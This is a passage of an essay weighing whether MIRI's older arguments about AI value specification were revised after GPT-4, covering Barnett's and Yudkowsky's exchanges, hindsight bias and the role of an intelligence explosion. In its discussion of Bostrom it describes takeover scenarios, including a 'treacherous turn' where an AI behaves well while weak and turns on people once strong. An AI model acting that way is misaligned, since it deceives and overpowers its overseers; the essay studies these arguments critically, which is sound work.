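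This argument may be correct about AI, but it is a doubtful reading of the older texts. Another commenter pointed out that it barely depends on values being complex. If a goal takes N bits to specify and each bit is set at random, the probability of getting it right is 1 in 2^N. For 100 bits, far fewer than human morality would take, that is about 1 in 10^30. By this argument, simple values would be nearly as hard to get right as complex ones. Yet Yudkowsky wrote on Arbital that if values were very simple, a nice AI might not have been especially hard to build. He was treating the amount to be specified as a difficulty in itself, as Barnett says.

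MIRI's terms also had different scopes. Yudkowsky presented value identification as one subproblem of alignment. On the 2017 page about "fully updated deference", he described its central problem as wanting a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value. He wrote that such a function "probably solves the whole problem", since a superintelligence would be good at finding out what state the universe is in. "The whole problem" could mean all of alignment or only all of value identification, but on either reading the function is what is missing. "Value learning" was broader, since in the 2017 agenda it meant designing an agent that learns its operators' preferences and also acts on them. "Friendliness" was broader still in Bensinger's essay.

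Barnett is right that MIRI people treated specifying human values as a separate difficulty from getting an AI to pursue them, at least when they wrote about value identification. But Yudkowsky is also right that they wanted the value function for an AI to maximise. A set of good answers that people can read would have been a means to that, and they don't present it as the goal in any of the passages in the table.

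### How good the function has to be

In his second step, Barnett uses an ordinary person's judgement as the standard. His opponents use a standard that can be very different. They want a function that stays correct when a very capable system searches for the outcome with the highest score.

Suppose a function agrees with human judgement except on one outcome in a million, which it wrongly rates above every good outcome. If these errors are scattered at random, a user who checks a thousand everyday outcomes has about a 0.1% chance of meeting one, so the function looks excellent. A system that examines ten million possible outcomes and picks the one with the highest score has a 99.995% chance of finding an error, and it will then choose an error. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why good answers to ordinary questions are only weak evidence about what happens under strong optimisation.

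Barnett thinks it would be unreasonable for MIRI to insist on the stricter standard, and inconsistent with the older essays. He has a good case for the 2007 essay. Yudkowsky writes there about the judgements "you would make", which are already in your head. Any bystander would also spot the failures he gives as examples. An ordinary person would quickly reject a plan to blow up the building, and so would GPT-4.

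But the same essay also sets the stricter standard, which is to match your own judgment of every outcome that a powerful system could bring about. Yudkowsky says that a more intelligent genie would do something neither he nor the reader would think of, and that you can't predict which of your values you'll need to judge its plan. He also distinguishes genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent" from those for which no wish is safe. A reader in 2007 could therefore have predicted that a weak genie would behave quite well.

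Others stated it before 2022. Bensinger wrote in 2013 that most humans, given unlimited power, would be unintentionally unfriendly, so copying an average person's judgement wouldn't be enough. A commenter on his essay warned about designs that appear to work while the AI is less capable than people but fail once it is more capable. Arbital's *Value identification problem* lists "edge instantiation" among the difficulties and gives the example of an AI that is asked to make people happy and fills the universe with the smallest objects that can be happy. Arbital's *List: value-alignment subjects* includes weak optimisation and the search for a measure of optimisation with no hidden "Edge". So people at MIRI were already considering whether to limit how hard an AI searches, which would make sense only if they doubted that any function they could get would survive a hard search.

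By the definitions used here, the stricter standard is an anticipated revision, if it is a revision at all. Barnett himself mentions edge instantiation as another big difficulty that people discussed extensively, but he doesn't say how GPT-4 would help with it.

Barnett also argues from *AGI Ruin*, published in June 2022, in which Yudkowsky wrote that he wasn't asking for an AI with exactly human values, only for one that doesn't kill everybody. Barnett saw two possibilities. Yudkowsky may have wanted a function much better than human judgement, which by his own account isn't needed for survival. Or he may have wanted one about as good as human judgement, in which case language models have come close to providing what he thought was missing in 2017.

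A third possibility is a standard under which the function needs to know fairly little but must apply what it knows very reliably. A child could make the judgement "Don't kill everybody", but the function would have to apply it correctly to every plan that a superintelligence could devise, including plans that no human could follow.

GPT-4's input also differs from that of the function Yudkowsky described in 2017, which takes a physical description of the universe. GPT-4 takes a text in which somebody has already described the outcome in human terms, and that person may have missed something or may be lying. Arbital gives the example of showing healthy patients to an AI that is supposed to cure cancer. The AI receives a pattern of pixels from a webcam, and someone has to get from those pixels to a goal about patients. Models that handle images, which Barnett was expecting, narrow this gap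 but still receive only what the camera captures.

GPT-4 is still relevant. One commentator who mostly sided with MIRI granted that it had to count as more than zero evidence, because people would have treated a GPT-4 without common sense as bad news. He thought GPT-4 had learned which answers people approve of when they can't think for long. He wrote that this works for now but would fail under much stronger optimisation.

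### When machines would understand language

Bensinger partly conceded the timing claim, admitting that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. This doesn't settle whether they had relied on AI mastering language late when they argued that alignment was hard.

Barnett guesses that they had, and Bensinger's 2013 essay gives him a little support. The essay raises seven objections to a proposal to solve "meaning-in-general", instruct the AI to satisfy our preferences, and wait for it to work out what they are. One is that the seed may not be sophisticated enough to grasp the instruction. Another is that programmers can't ask a superintelligence what code to build it with. Four more are about meaning itself, which might turn out to be thousands of separate problems, or harder to capture than ethics. Only one is about motivation. Bensinger says that even an AI that understands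 commands has a lot of dangerous room in the "do" part of "do what you're told".

Bensinger argued that language offers no shortcut to alignment, partly because language is also hard. He didn't claim that this is why alignment is hard, but he did write that the linguistic competence of a general AI "isn't easy or solved". Language models have weakened that part of his answer a good deal, but the objection about motivation doesn't depend on when machines learn English. Bostrom similarly argued that people can't wait until an AI easily understands their intentions, because by then it would resist changes to its goals. But neither man gives a date or says that the interval must be short, and Bensinger's essay is evidence of his own views, not of what Yudkowsky or Soares expected.

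A reviewer of Barnett's post described how the timing and specification claims could fit together. The reviewer recalled that people in 2007 knew a superintelligence could put approximate human values into a convenient form, but expected it to kill them first, so extracting the values safely looked impossible. By 2023 a language model could do it without killing anyone. If that was the reasoning, specification looked hard partly because people expected that no safe machine could help with it.

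### A verdict on each claim

The specification claim needs three rows, because the evidence differs for writing the function, learning it, and deciding how good it must be.

| Claim | Did MIRI people make it before 2022? | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| AI will not understand human values | No. They denied it for superintelligent systems | High |
| Writing the function by hand is hard | Yes, repeatedly | Very high |
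| Learning the function from people is hard | Yes, though they rarely said how hard | Fairly high |
| A function with ordinary human judgement would be enough | Some examples suggest it, but several passages demand more | Low |
| Making an AI pursue the function is hard | Yes, by 2013 | High |
| Pursuit is nearly the whole difficulty | Not in the passages cited from before 2018 | Moderate |
| Good language ability will come late | They didn't expect it early, but only hinted that it would come late | Moderate |
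| Specification looked hard because language would come late | Perhaps in part, for Bensinger | Low |

Barnett is right that people at MIRI said human values would be hard to specify, and that they didn't mean only that an AI wouldn't care about those values. His conclusion about the present is partly right. GPT-4 showed that a machine can learn to judge everyday outcomes sensibly, and to give its judgements openly, well before it is capable enough to take over the world. Nobody at MIRI seems to have predicted this. But the problem MIRI described included reliability under strong optimisation, and good answers from a chatbot are a much smaller step towards that.

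### Later restatements

About a year after his post, Barnett wrote that he had been careless with his language and that answering MIRI in its own terms had been a mistake. He restated his point without the function, saying that around 2015 many people who thought about AI safety, particularly on LessWrong, expected a general AI to receive a specific goal and pursue it rigidly to a harmful extreme, whereas language models usually carry out an instruction as the user meant it. This version is easier to follow, but it is harder to check because it describes the views of a community, while the original named three people. It also concerns how models behave rather than whether anyone can consult a legible function. Someone could therefore accept it and reject what Barnett said about value identification, or the reverse.

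Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in 2025, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that training on human data does make an AI care more about human concepts, "but this doesn't help much". Human data makes those concepts more prominent in the AI's thinking, and the AI learns facts about words such as "love" and "kindness" because these help it to predict text. They compare the benefit to asking monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare, which improves the odds astronomically but leaves them hopeless. They write that what a more advanced AI pursues will depend on where many internal forces happen to settle. In their view, even an AI that cared about something people care about would probably turn out badly, because caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target.

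This answer is almost entirely about whether an AI would pursue human values, and it doesn't use the wish or the missing function. Yudkowsky and Soares didn't invent the pursuit claim to deal with chatbots, since MIRI's 2017 agenda had already made it, with the contraception example. But the agenda also said that nobody could plausibly write out what an AI's operators want, even for simple tasks. Only the narrow target remains from that older claim about specification, and Yudkowsky and Soares now use it to describe what training might produce by accident, not what a programmer would have to write.

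## How far to trust later explanations and memories of what was meant

Yudkowsky also told readers how to take the old argument in a note he put above *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, his 2007 essay about the Outcome Pump, in May 2024. He writes that people are misrepresenting the essay as proof that he or MIRI once thought it would be very hard to get superintelligences to understand or predict human values. He calls this obviously false, and adds that if the essay had been about what AIs can't do, its main example would have used an AI. He says the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, which matters because it bears on how much people have to get an AI to want.

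The claims in the note need different kinds of support. Anyone can check that the story contains no AI. MIRI's other texts show that it didn't hold the understanding claim. But Yudkowsky also says that the point of the 2007 essay belonged to a larger argument, which the essay never sets out. For that claim, readers must rely on his word, given seventeen years later and in his own defence, and on any other evidence they can find.

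### Reasons to believe the author

An author knows which conclusion he was working towards and which misreading he was trying to prevent. The 2007 essay was one of a long series of posts, so someone who reads it alone can easily mistake one step of the argument for the whole.

His account is more believable if it agrees with texts from before the dispute, and it partly does. Near the end of the essay, he writes that a safe genie must share the values that led you to make the wish, and that with such a genie you wouldn't need to wish at all. He was already writing about the genie's values, so he didn't invent that theme in 2024. Bensinger's "The genie knows, but doesn't care" links to the essay, so someone had connected it with the difference between knowing and caring by September 2013, nine years before the chatbots.

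Yudkowsky explained himself at greater length in a 2024 comment. He says the essay is about having to get a full description of what people want into a system's preferences, all 13,333 bits of it (answers to yes-or-no questions), if that is how many it takes. As he reads it, the essay leaves open how hard this is, and people might even be able to type in the answers. He also asks whether he is just making up "post-hoc excuses", and replies that if asked in 2007 whether a superintelligence could predict human judgements at least as well as today's language models do, he would have said "OBVIOUSLY yes".

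### Reasons for caution

Authors have an interest in having been right. If an author who meant something always says so when challenged, and one who didn't says so 60% of the time, out of pride or faulty memory, the claim has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. It moves a reader from 50% to about 63% confidence that he meant it. An admission of error can be much stronger evidence. If 30% of people who failed to foresee something would admit it, and only 1% of people who did foresee it would say they hadn't, the ratio is 30, and an admission moves the reader from 50% to 97% confidence that it is true. These figures are invented, but they show why Bensinger's concession about GPT-3 and GPT-4 deserves more weight than a denial with no other support.

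A later explanation can also leave out part of what the author wrote. Yudkowsky's comment separates the amount of work from its difficulty, but the essay does discuss difficulty. It describes a seemingly unlimited number of patches to the wish, compares writing them to programming a chess machine with a move for every possible position, and says that a project to write safe wishes is probably futile. A reader in 2007 would have concluded that at least one way of specifying values was hopeless. In October 2024, Yudkowsky described the essay as showing that "crisp physical predicates" won't work for saying what you want. That description is much closer to Barnett's reading than the comment about 13,333 bits is.

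One commenter objected that complexity can't separate wanting from predicting, because a complex function is also harder to learn to predict. Under a common way of modelling learning, a function that takes K bits to describe starts with a probability of about 1 in 2^K, and a learner needs roughly K bits of evidence to find it. So the complexity of human values should make them harder to understand as well as to instil. A defender can reply that evidence from the world corrects a system's false predictions but not its unwanted goals. This reply is sensible, but it adds a premise that the essay doesn't contain.

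Barnett's more basic objection was that he was responding to what Yudkowsky had written, not to what Yudkowsky was thinking at the time, which nobody else can know. He added that many people had long read the essay as explaining part of why alignment is hard.

Whether to rely on Yudkowsky's later explanation depends on the question. Someone who wants to know what he believed in 2007 should listen to him. But a later version of the argument counts as an anticipated revision only if a dated earlier text asserts its content, and a private intention doesn't qualify. If he meant in 2007 that only the AI's preferences matter, but readers reasonably took his words more broadly, then he was consistent and the published argument still changed.

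### Whether the note answers Barnett

Barnett said in the comments under the essay that his 2023 post didn't make the mistake the note describes. Another participant agreed, pointing out that the post warns against that reading and mentions the 2007 essay only twice. One mention distinguishes Barnett from people who do make the mistake, and the other concerns whether giving an AI one person's values would be enough.

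Neither claimed to know whether the note was aimed at Barnett. The note answers the claim that MIRI expected superintelligences to be bad at understanding people, but not the claim that MIRI thought values would be hard to write down.

The same participant added that he could speak only for the current version of Barnett's post, because Barnett had edited it. Edits make evidence harder to date. A warning in a post from October 2023 may have been added later, just as an essay from 2007 now has a note from 2024 at the top.

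The participant also distinguished Yudkowsky's larger argument of 2007 from MIRI's position in 2016 and 2017, and thought Barnett was interested only in the later position. In the note, Yudkowsky refers to "a larger argument" without dating it. He may be right about his own reasoning in 2007 even if MIRI was making a somewhat different case ten years later.

A critic who replied to the longer comment tried to make Yudkowsky's explanation testable. On a charitable reading, the critic said, Yudkowsky had expected AI to have trouble interpreting wishes only once it was far more capable than GPT-4. The present evidence would then not count against his theory, so the critic asked him at what level of capability the trouble should begin. The critic asked whether it would count against the theory if a model could work remotely, pursue goals over several months and do as people intended, and still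 let them shut it off. The critic also asked whether it would count if AI-driven research had put strawberries on sale that were identical down to the cell, and everyone was still alive. An answer would give later readers a dated claim to hold Yudkowsky to, though it couldn't prove what he meant in 2007.

### Remembering one's own predictions

Honest people also misremember what they expected. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students to estimate how likely various events were, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. After the trips, they asked the students without warning to recall their estimates, or reconstruct any they had forgotten, and to say which of the events had happened.

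Fischhoff and Beyth published the results in *"I Knew It Would Happen"* (1975). When the students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. They also remembered giving lower probabilities to events they believed hadn't happened, though this effect was weaker. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. About two-thirds of the students showed it when two weeks separated the tasks, and more than four-fifths did after three to six months.

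Later researchers have found hindsight bias many times. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 results from 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, about 65% of people who know an outcome will give it a higher probability than the average person who doesn't. *Retrospective and Prospective Hindsight Bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) repeated another of Fischhoff's experiments with 890 participants and found the bias again. The participants learned how an obscure historical episode had ended, then said what they would have thought likely without knowing. That task is close to what Yudkowsky does when he says how he would have answered a question in 2007.

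But hindsight bias is more likely to affect some of his statements than others. Language models turned out to have good judgment about everyday situations long before anyone had built a superintelligence. A person with hindsight bias would tend to remember having expected this, but Yudkowsky claims only that he expected it of superintelligences, and MIRI's texts from before the chatbots support him. The bias is a greater concern for his statement that the larger argument was about making AI care. Chatbots have damaged that part of the old case least, so a defender would find it easiest to remember as central.

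In Fischhoff and Beyth's study, memories moved towards what people *believed* had happened. The two sides in the AI dispute disagree about what has happened, so their memories may move in different directions. Someone who thinks GPT-4 largely solved value specification may remember MIRI's old predictions as more clearly wrong than they were, while someone who thinks it solved nothing important may remember them as more clearly right.

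Even an author can misremember small details of his own text. The person in the burning building is your mother in the 2007 essay but your grandmother in the longer 2024 comment. The change doesn't affect the argument, but it is a reason to reread an essay before relying on anyone's summary of it, including the author's.

### A critic's memory of a Facebook discussion

Critics forget things too. Yarrow Bouchard, who had argued with Tristan about the Mechanize essay, also commented on MIRI's fundraiser at the end of 2025. She recalled that around 2015 or 2016 Yudkowsky still thought symbolic AI was more likely than deep learning to lead to human-level general AI. Symbolic AI applies explicit rules to symbols, whereas deep learning trains many-layered neural networks on data. She complained that he had later changed his view without explaining why.

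Another commenter replied that this was "made up, as far as I can tell", and quoted Yudkowsky's 2008 essay "Logical or Connectionist AI?", where he wrote that even a computer as big as the moon would not get general intelligence out of the systems usually called good old-fashioned AI. The commenter added that his earlier paper, "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", was also unfavourable to symbolic AI.

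Bouchard answered that she was thinking of a discussion in a Facebook group, where Yudkowsky had specifically said that deep learning was not the royal road to general AI. She said she didn't know what sort of system he had in mind instead, and that he might have changed his mind since 2008. She was right that a text from 2008 can't settle what he thought in 2016. But doubting deep learning doesn't mean favouring symbolic AI, and one reader pointed out that many methods are neither, including support vector machines, probabilistic programming and evolutionary methods. Another reader asked her to find the discussion, and agreed that such a statement would count against Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster.

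She found the old comments, and on 18 January 2026 she added corrections to at least three of her own comments within half an hour. She left the original words visible, crossing them out in one case. She wrote that she had misremembered important details of exchanges with Yudkowsky and Bensinger around 2016 to 2018, asked readers to treat her recollection as unreliable, and linked to an account of what she had found. In the corrections, she dated the exchanges somewhat later than she had remembered and mentioned a second person from MIRI. People sometimes credit one speaker with another's remark, but saying that this happened here would be a guess.

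A question posted on LessWrong in 2023 appears to describe the same memory and also uses the phrase "royal road". Its writer remembered Yudkowsky's doubts about neural networks but was less sure that he had leaned towards symbolic AI. The question provides a second person's recollection of the doubts only if someone other than Bouchard wrote it. Otherwise it adds no support, and it shows that by 2025 Bouchard was asserting without qualification what had been the least certain part of the memory.

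Bouchard's withdrawal of the recollection doesn't show that Yudkowsky had expected deep learning to succeed. In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky mocked people for still selling neural networks as a revolutionary idea after thirty years. After GPT-4 came out, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he used to say that stacking more layers of transformers, the networks behind modern chatbots, wouldn't lead all the way to general AI. He said GPT-4 had gone further than he expected, and agreed that his intuition had been wrong. Whether this mistake should have changed his argument is a separate question, since a MIRI employee maintains that the choice of architecture never mattered to the argument.

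Another dated text counts against the idea that people close to MIRI expected symbolic AI to win. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a participant says that the fastest route to general AI is probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", and contrasts this with the very different design someone would choose if safety came first. A listener could easily remember the design that people at MIRI wanted as the one they predicted. The passage isn't good evidence about Yudkowsky himself, though, because the speaker later refers to "Eliezer's model" in the third person.

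"Made up" was too harsh for what seems to have been an honest mistake. Nobody else in the exchange had produced the Facebook comments, so the correction depended on Bouchard's willingness to look for them and report what she found. She also had reasons to avoid the subject. In a December 2025 post in *Yarrow's Quick takes* (Bouchard, 2023), a page of short posts she has kept since 2023, she described how the Effective Altruism Forum limits people to one comment a day once enough users vote them down. Votes on a post about MIRI triggered her own limit, and she wrote that the limits made her reluctant to criticise certain organisations.

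In the same month, Bouchard had checked other people's memories against dated texts. Some LessWrong members credit the site with warning about covid unusually early. She searched for its oldest posts on the subject and found that shops in several North American cities had sold out of masks before the first post appeared. Posters didn't sound really worried until mid-to-late February 2020. She concluded that the story of LessWrong's foresight was a myth. Someone might still find an earlier warning in a comment or a private message, but anyone who believes the story should now have to produce one.

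### Skinner's warnings

Historians of philosophy have faced similar problems. In *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969), Quentin Skinner criticised scholars who look for later doctrines in earlier texts. One of his examples is Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century writer who distinguished the executive role of a ruler from the legislative role of the people. Modern scholars had debated whether he held the doctrine of the separation of powers. Skinner thought the question was misguided, because the doctrine grew out of arguments that Marsilius could not have known.

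Yudkowsky made a similar complaint in October 2024. Barnett had said that the 2007 essay portrays a problem of "outer alignment", which means giving an AI an objective that captures what people want. "Inner alignment" means getting the AI to adopt that objective. Yudkowsky objected that somebody else had invented the distinction between the two years after the essay, and that he didn't consider it clear. Barnett replied that he was only using a convenient label.

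One way to test whether a later label distorts an earlier text is to restate the claim without the label. Barnett did this when he described the problem as the difficulty of defining exactly what you want, for instance when designing a utility function. Anyone could have written that in 2007, and the essay supports it. So "outer" is a harmless name for the problem, but it misleads if a critic infers from it that Yudkowsky had divided alignment into two parts and assigned the essay to one of them. Defenders need the same test, because a sentence from 2007 that resembles a reply from 2024 anticipates it only if Yudkowsky was already making that claim.

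Skinner also warned against assuming that a writer's works must form a single consistent system. Scholars who assume this explain away what may be real contradictions or changes of mind. Yudkowsky encourages this when he says he would have given the same answer in 1997, 2007 and 2017 about how well a superintelligence would understand people. He may be right about that answer, but this doesn't mean his other views were equally stable. Critics make the same assumption when they combine his statements from different years and accuse him of believing the result.

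Skinner held that nobody can have meant something he could never be brought to accept as a correct description of what he meant. This gives authors considerable authority, so Yudkowsky's rejection of the understanding claim deserves respect. But Skinner added that an observer may sometimes explain a person's behaviour more fully than the person can. He was also writing mostly about dead authors, who, unlike living ones, can't revise their explanations in the middle of an argument.

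### Ranking the evidence

When different kinds of evidence about an old claim conflict, this order is a reasonable default, from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it is best for | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text with a secure date | What the author asserted | It may be ambiguous, and web pages change | The 2008 essay on symbolic AI |
| Responses from readers at the time | What the words conveyed | Readers make mistakes, and unpopular ones may stay silent | Comments on Bensinger's 2013 essay |
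| Later testimony against the speaker's interest | What the speaker failed to foresee | People often concede only part of an error | Bensinger on GPT-3 and GPT-4 |
| Later testimony in the speaker's defence | What the speaker intended | Interest and hindsight | The May 2024 note |
| Memory without a document | Where to look for a document | Details change and speakers get confused | The Facebook discussion |

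The second row deserves more attention than it has had in this dispute. More than a dozen posts and comments from before 2010 link to the 2007 essay, including Yudkowsky's own "Magical Categories". They show what he thought the essay established when he used it to support a further point, and what other people had learned from it when they cited it. Reading all of them would give better evidence about the essay's role than either Barnett's guess or Yudkowsky's note.

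Memories become less reliable as they pass from one person to another. In the discussion under the 2023 question, one commenter guessed that Yudkowsky had changed his mind about neural networks because of AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. The commenter had once heard a former MIRI employee say that Yudkowsky was surprised by the match. The former employee could have misjudged Yudkowsky's surprise or misreported it, and the commenter could have misremembered the report. If each of these three steps is 80% reliable and the errors are independent, all three are right only 51% of the time. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had written about the match at the time, and that text would be worth searching for.

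Evidence lower in the table can help to choose between readings that a dated text allows, but it shouldn't override what the text plainly asserts. The 2007 essay leaves open whether a superintelligence would understand people, so Yudkowsky's note can reasonably count against reading the essay as a denial. But the essay does assert that writing a safe wish condition by condition is hard, so his later comment that it says nothing about difficulty shouldn't override the text.

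## Deciding whether an abandoned premise was essential to the old argument

Some revisions drop a premise without adding a new claim. Evidence counts against the premise, or its proponent stops using it, and she says that the argument never needed it. She may well be right, because people often mention beliefs that their argument doesn't depend on. A geologist who warns of an earthquake can be wrong about next week's weather without weakening the warning. But anyone can call a premise unnecessary after it has failed, so the claim needs checking against the old text.

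### Deleting a premise

The test is to take a text with a secure date, strike out the premise and everything the author derived from it, and see whether the conclusion still follows with the same confidence. The result depends heavily on how confident the conclusion was. Let C be a catastrophe and D an abrupt jump in AI capability. Then

P(C) = P(C | D) × P(D) + P(C | not-D) × P(not-D)

Suppose that a catastrophe has a probability of 95% if there is a jump and 40% if there isn't. These figures are invented.

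| | A jump is certain | A jump is as likely as not | There will be no jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | 95% | 67.5% | 40% |
| "Catastrophe is a real possibility" | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| "Catastrophe is more likely than not" | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| "Catastrophe is nearly certain" | Holds | Fails | Fails |

The jump is unnecessary for the first of these conclusions and essential for the last. A defender who says the danger never depended on a jump may be thinking of the first, while a critic who says it obviously did is thinking of the last.

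Near-certainty is hard to defend without the premise. Suppose an author puts the probability of a jump at 50% and the probability of catastrophe at 95%. Even if a jump would make catastrophe certain, she must think catastrophe is at least 90% likely without one. She therefore needs a second argument that doesn't rely on a jump and is almost as strong as the first.

The test also has to use what people knew when the text appeared. In 2008 no program came close to general intelligence, and self-improvement explained how a modest program could become a superintelligence. By 2025 developers had come much closer through ordinary research, so a writer could leave self-improvement out and still explain where a superintelligence would come from. Vaniver had described a similar change in a 2019 comment on Ngo's post. A premise can therefore be essential to an old text even if a newer one doesn't need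 it. If the argument in the 2025 book still works with self-improvement removed, that doesn't show that the older argument could have done without it.

Deleting premises one at a time can hide their importance. If two independent routes to catastrophe each have a probability of 80%, the overall probability of catastrophe is 96%, and removing either route lowers it only to 80%. Each route looks dispensable while the other remains, but an author who abandons both has no argument left for catastrophe. A critic should therefore delete all the abandoned premises together.

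### "Superintelligence" without a jump

Tom Adamczewski applied something close to this test to Bostrom's 2014 book while he was at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, concluded that *Superintelligence* relies on a discontinuous jump in the capabilities of one AI system. He thought that three steps in the book need the jump:

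- A single system gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough of a lead to dominate the world. For this it has to be far ahead of the next-best AI as well as of people. If many systems improve gradually, none of them is likely to get that far ahead.
- People can't solve alignment by trial and error. With gradual progress, they could learn from the failures of weaker systems.
- The AI makes a "treacherous turn", behaving well while it is weak and turning on people once it is strong. One commenter on Adamczewski's summary explained that, without a jump, less capable systems would presumably try to deceive people first and get caught.

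Adamczewski wrote that without these steps, the book doesn't support its conclusion that an existential catastrophe is likely. He didn't claim that the danger disappears, and he noted that Christiano and Katja Grace, another AI risk researcher, no longer assumed the jump but still expected badly aligned AI to push human values aside. However, they seemed undecided about whether to call the result an existential risk, and newer arguments like theirs were generally less detailed than the old ones.

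Replies to Adamczewski described some of what might happen without a jump. The same commenter doubted that people would fix misalignment just because they saw it early, since it could be hard to fix and the system might be "aligned enough" to be useful. Another imagined decades of worsening accidents, with countries disagreeing bitterly about what to do, until one caused an existential catastrophe. These scenarios make a catastrophe without a jump quite believable, but neither commenter tried to show that it was likely.

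A third pointed out that many people who rely on a jump may think it probably won't happen. If a jump has a 10% probability and would cause a catastrophe half the time, it adds a 5% risk of catastrophe, which is more than enough to worry about. So an author's argument can depend on a premise she doesn't believe, and the fact that she never predicted a jump doesn't show that her argument works without one.

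The LessWrong post *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* offers a milder reading of the same history, in which people kept their basic assumptions and only became less confident of a discontinuous takeoff. Even that loss of confidence can change the conclusion a great deal. If the probability of catastrophe is 90% with a discontinuous takeoff and 10% without one, lowering the probability of such a takeoff from 80% to 20% lowers the probability of catastrophe from 74% to 26%.

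Ben Garfinkel, also at the Future of Humanity Institute, objected that the classic arguments often involve a massive jump in a single system's capabilities, which he called the "brain in the box" scenario (interview in Lempel, Wiblin and Harris 2020, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*). He thought it at least as natural to imagine AI taking over more tasks each year. In that case, the first system that could do everything a person can would arrive in a world already full of AI systems that were better than people at most things. People would probably have seen small safety failures before large ones, and would have had time to prepare.

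Garfinkel didn't think this settled the matter. People have long known about climate change and still haven't dealt with it adequately, although he thought they were much better off for the warning. His overall view also depended on how strong the conclusion was. He still supported more work on AI safety, but he wasn't comfortable telling people that AI was the most important problem by a large margin. He disagreed with much of the more rigorous writing. He found the newer arguments more plausible, but they sometimes amounted to a couple of blog posts.

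These two reconstructions are valuable because both men understood Bostrom well and wrote before the chatbots, so they couldn't have adjusted their readings to blame or excuse anyone over chatbots. Their work shows that informed readers in 2019 and 2020 thought the best-known version of the argument depended heavily on a jump. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, similarly says that a decisive strategic advantage and a single important deployment event both arguably require a large discontinuity.

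But Adamczewski and Garfinkel worked at the same institute, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers would be. Adamczewski was also reading Bostrom, who wasn't at MIRI, so his result may not apply to Yudkowsky. Other informed readers base the argument on different premises. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released, Grace published *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which outlines the case before criticising it. The outline starts from the claim that superhuman systems would probably be goal-directed, and gives economic value as one reason. A critic who says that "the argument" always depended on a jump should therefore say whose argument he means.

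### Collier's review and Harms's reply

The same disagreement arose over MIRI when the 2025 book appeared. In *More Was Possible*, her review in the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier describes an "intelligence explosion", or "FOOM", as part of MIRI's worldview. In this process, AI becomes better than people at AI research and builds better AI, and the cycle repeats until one system surpasses humanity as a whole. She calls this essential to MIRI's next claim, that the resulting superintelligence will want to kill us, because any values people try to give it will warp during the process.

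Yet Yudkowsky and Soares hardly defend the idea in the book. Collier counts two sentences about it in the introduction. She thinks the later chapters need it, because Yudkowsky and Soares claim there that humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence. She expects people to get more than one try if AI improves continuously, even if it improves fairly fast. She also connects the premise to the policy that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, under which nobody could own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Other safety researchers, who expect to learn from weaker systems, see much less reason for such a rule.

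Max Harms, the MIRI researcher who had called the evolution analogy imperfect, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He granted that MIRI had talked about an intelligence explosion since its early days as the Singularity Institute, but denied that it was "a key plank" in the story of why AI is dangerous. To show this, he went through a summary of the book by another reviewer, Peter Wildeford, and asked which points required an explosion. He found that four didn't: that people can eventually build superintelligence, that its mind will be alien to us, that training won't reliably make it nice, and that it will want power whatever its goals are. He spent more time on the fifth point, that we get only one chance, and argued that it doesn't require an explosion either.

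This is the deletion test, and Harms seems right about the first four points. But he applied it to a text from 2025, so he showed at most that the newest version does not need an intelligence explosion. He also wrote that even with relatively slow progress, "the likeliest outcome is still catastrophe", which is a weaker claim than Wildeford's sixth point, that superintelligence will lead to human extinction with near certainty. Harms says in a footnote that he and some others at MIRI are more optimistic than Yudkowsky, so Yudkowsky's conclusion could depend on the explosion even if Harms's does not.

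Harms also said that one of the most useful things he learned from the book was that the core arguments don't depend on FOOM. If a researcher at MIRI learned this from a book published in 2025, the earlier texts can't have made it very obvious. He may have meant only that the book explains it unusually well, but his remark still makes it easier to understand why outsiders thought FOOM was central.

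Bensinger's 2013 essay about the genie provides better evidence. If we delete the self-improving "seed" from it, his main point survives, because a system can still understand a wish without caring about it. The premise was therefore not essential to that point. It was important to his claim that programmers must set the goals without such a system's help, which becomes weaker if people might work for years with systems that are useful but not yet dangerous.

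An old passage in which Yudkowsky's argument reaches catastrophe without relying on self-improvement would help Harms more than any test of the 2025 book. A commenter on the LessWrong question *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving* remembers him saying that an AI might threaten human survival without self-improvement, but asks not to be pressed for the source. Even if someone found the passage, "might be a threat" would support only the weakest conclusion in the table above.

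### What Collier withdrew and what she kept

Harms quoted Collier's review as saying the explosion was "load-bearing for everything that follows". In the current copy of the review, Collier writes "fast takeoff" at that point in the argument, and the quoted phrase is gone. She also reports that Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version by saying his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff, and she says she disagrees.

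Collier explained the change in the comments under Harms's post. She had tried in several drafts to distinguish an explosion from a fast takeoff and a radical discontinuity, then chose the most extreme formulation, which she now agreed was "not accurate". She still held that the book's argument needs a radical discontinuity between the first AI with general intelligence and the systems before it. She thought MIRI's case might be plausible without one, but couldn't see how it could be certain. She would have agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares if they had argued only that the chance of everyone dying was unacceptably high.

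Her distinctions matter for the test, because a person can delete one of these premises and keep the others:

- Self-improvement means that AI systems do the work of making AI better.
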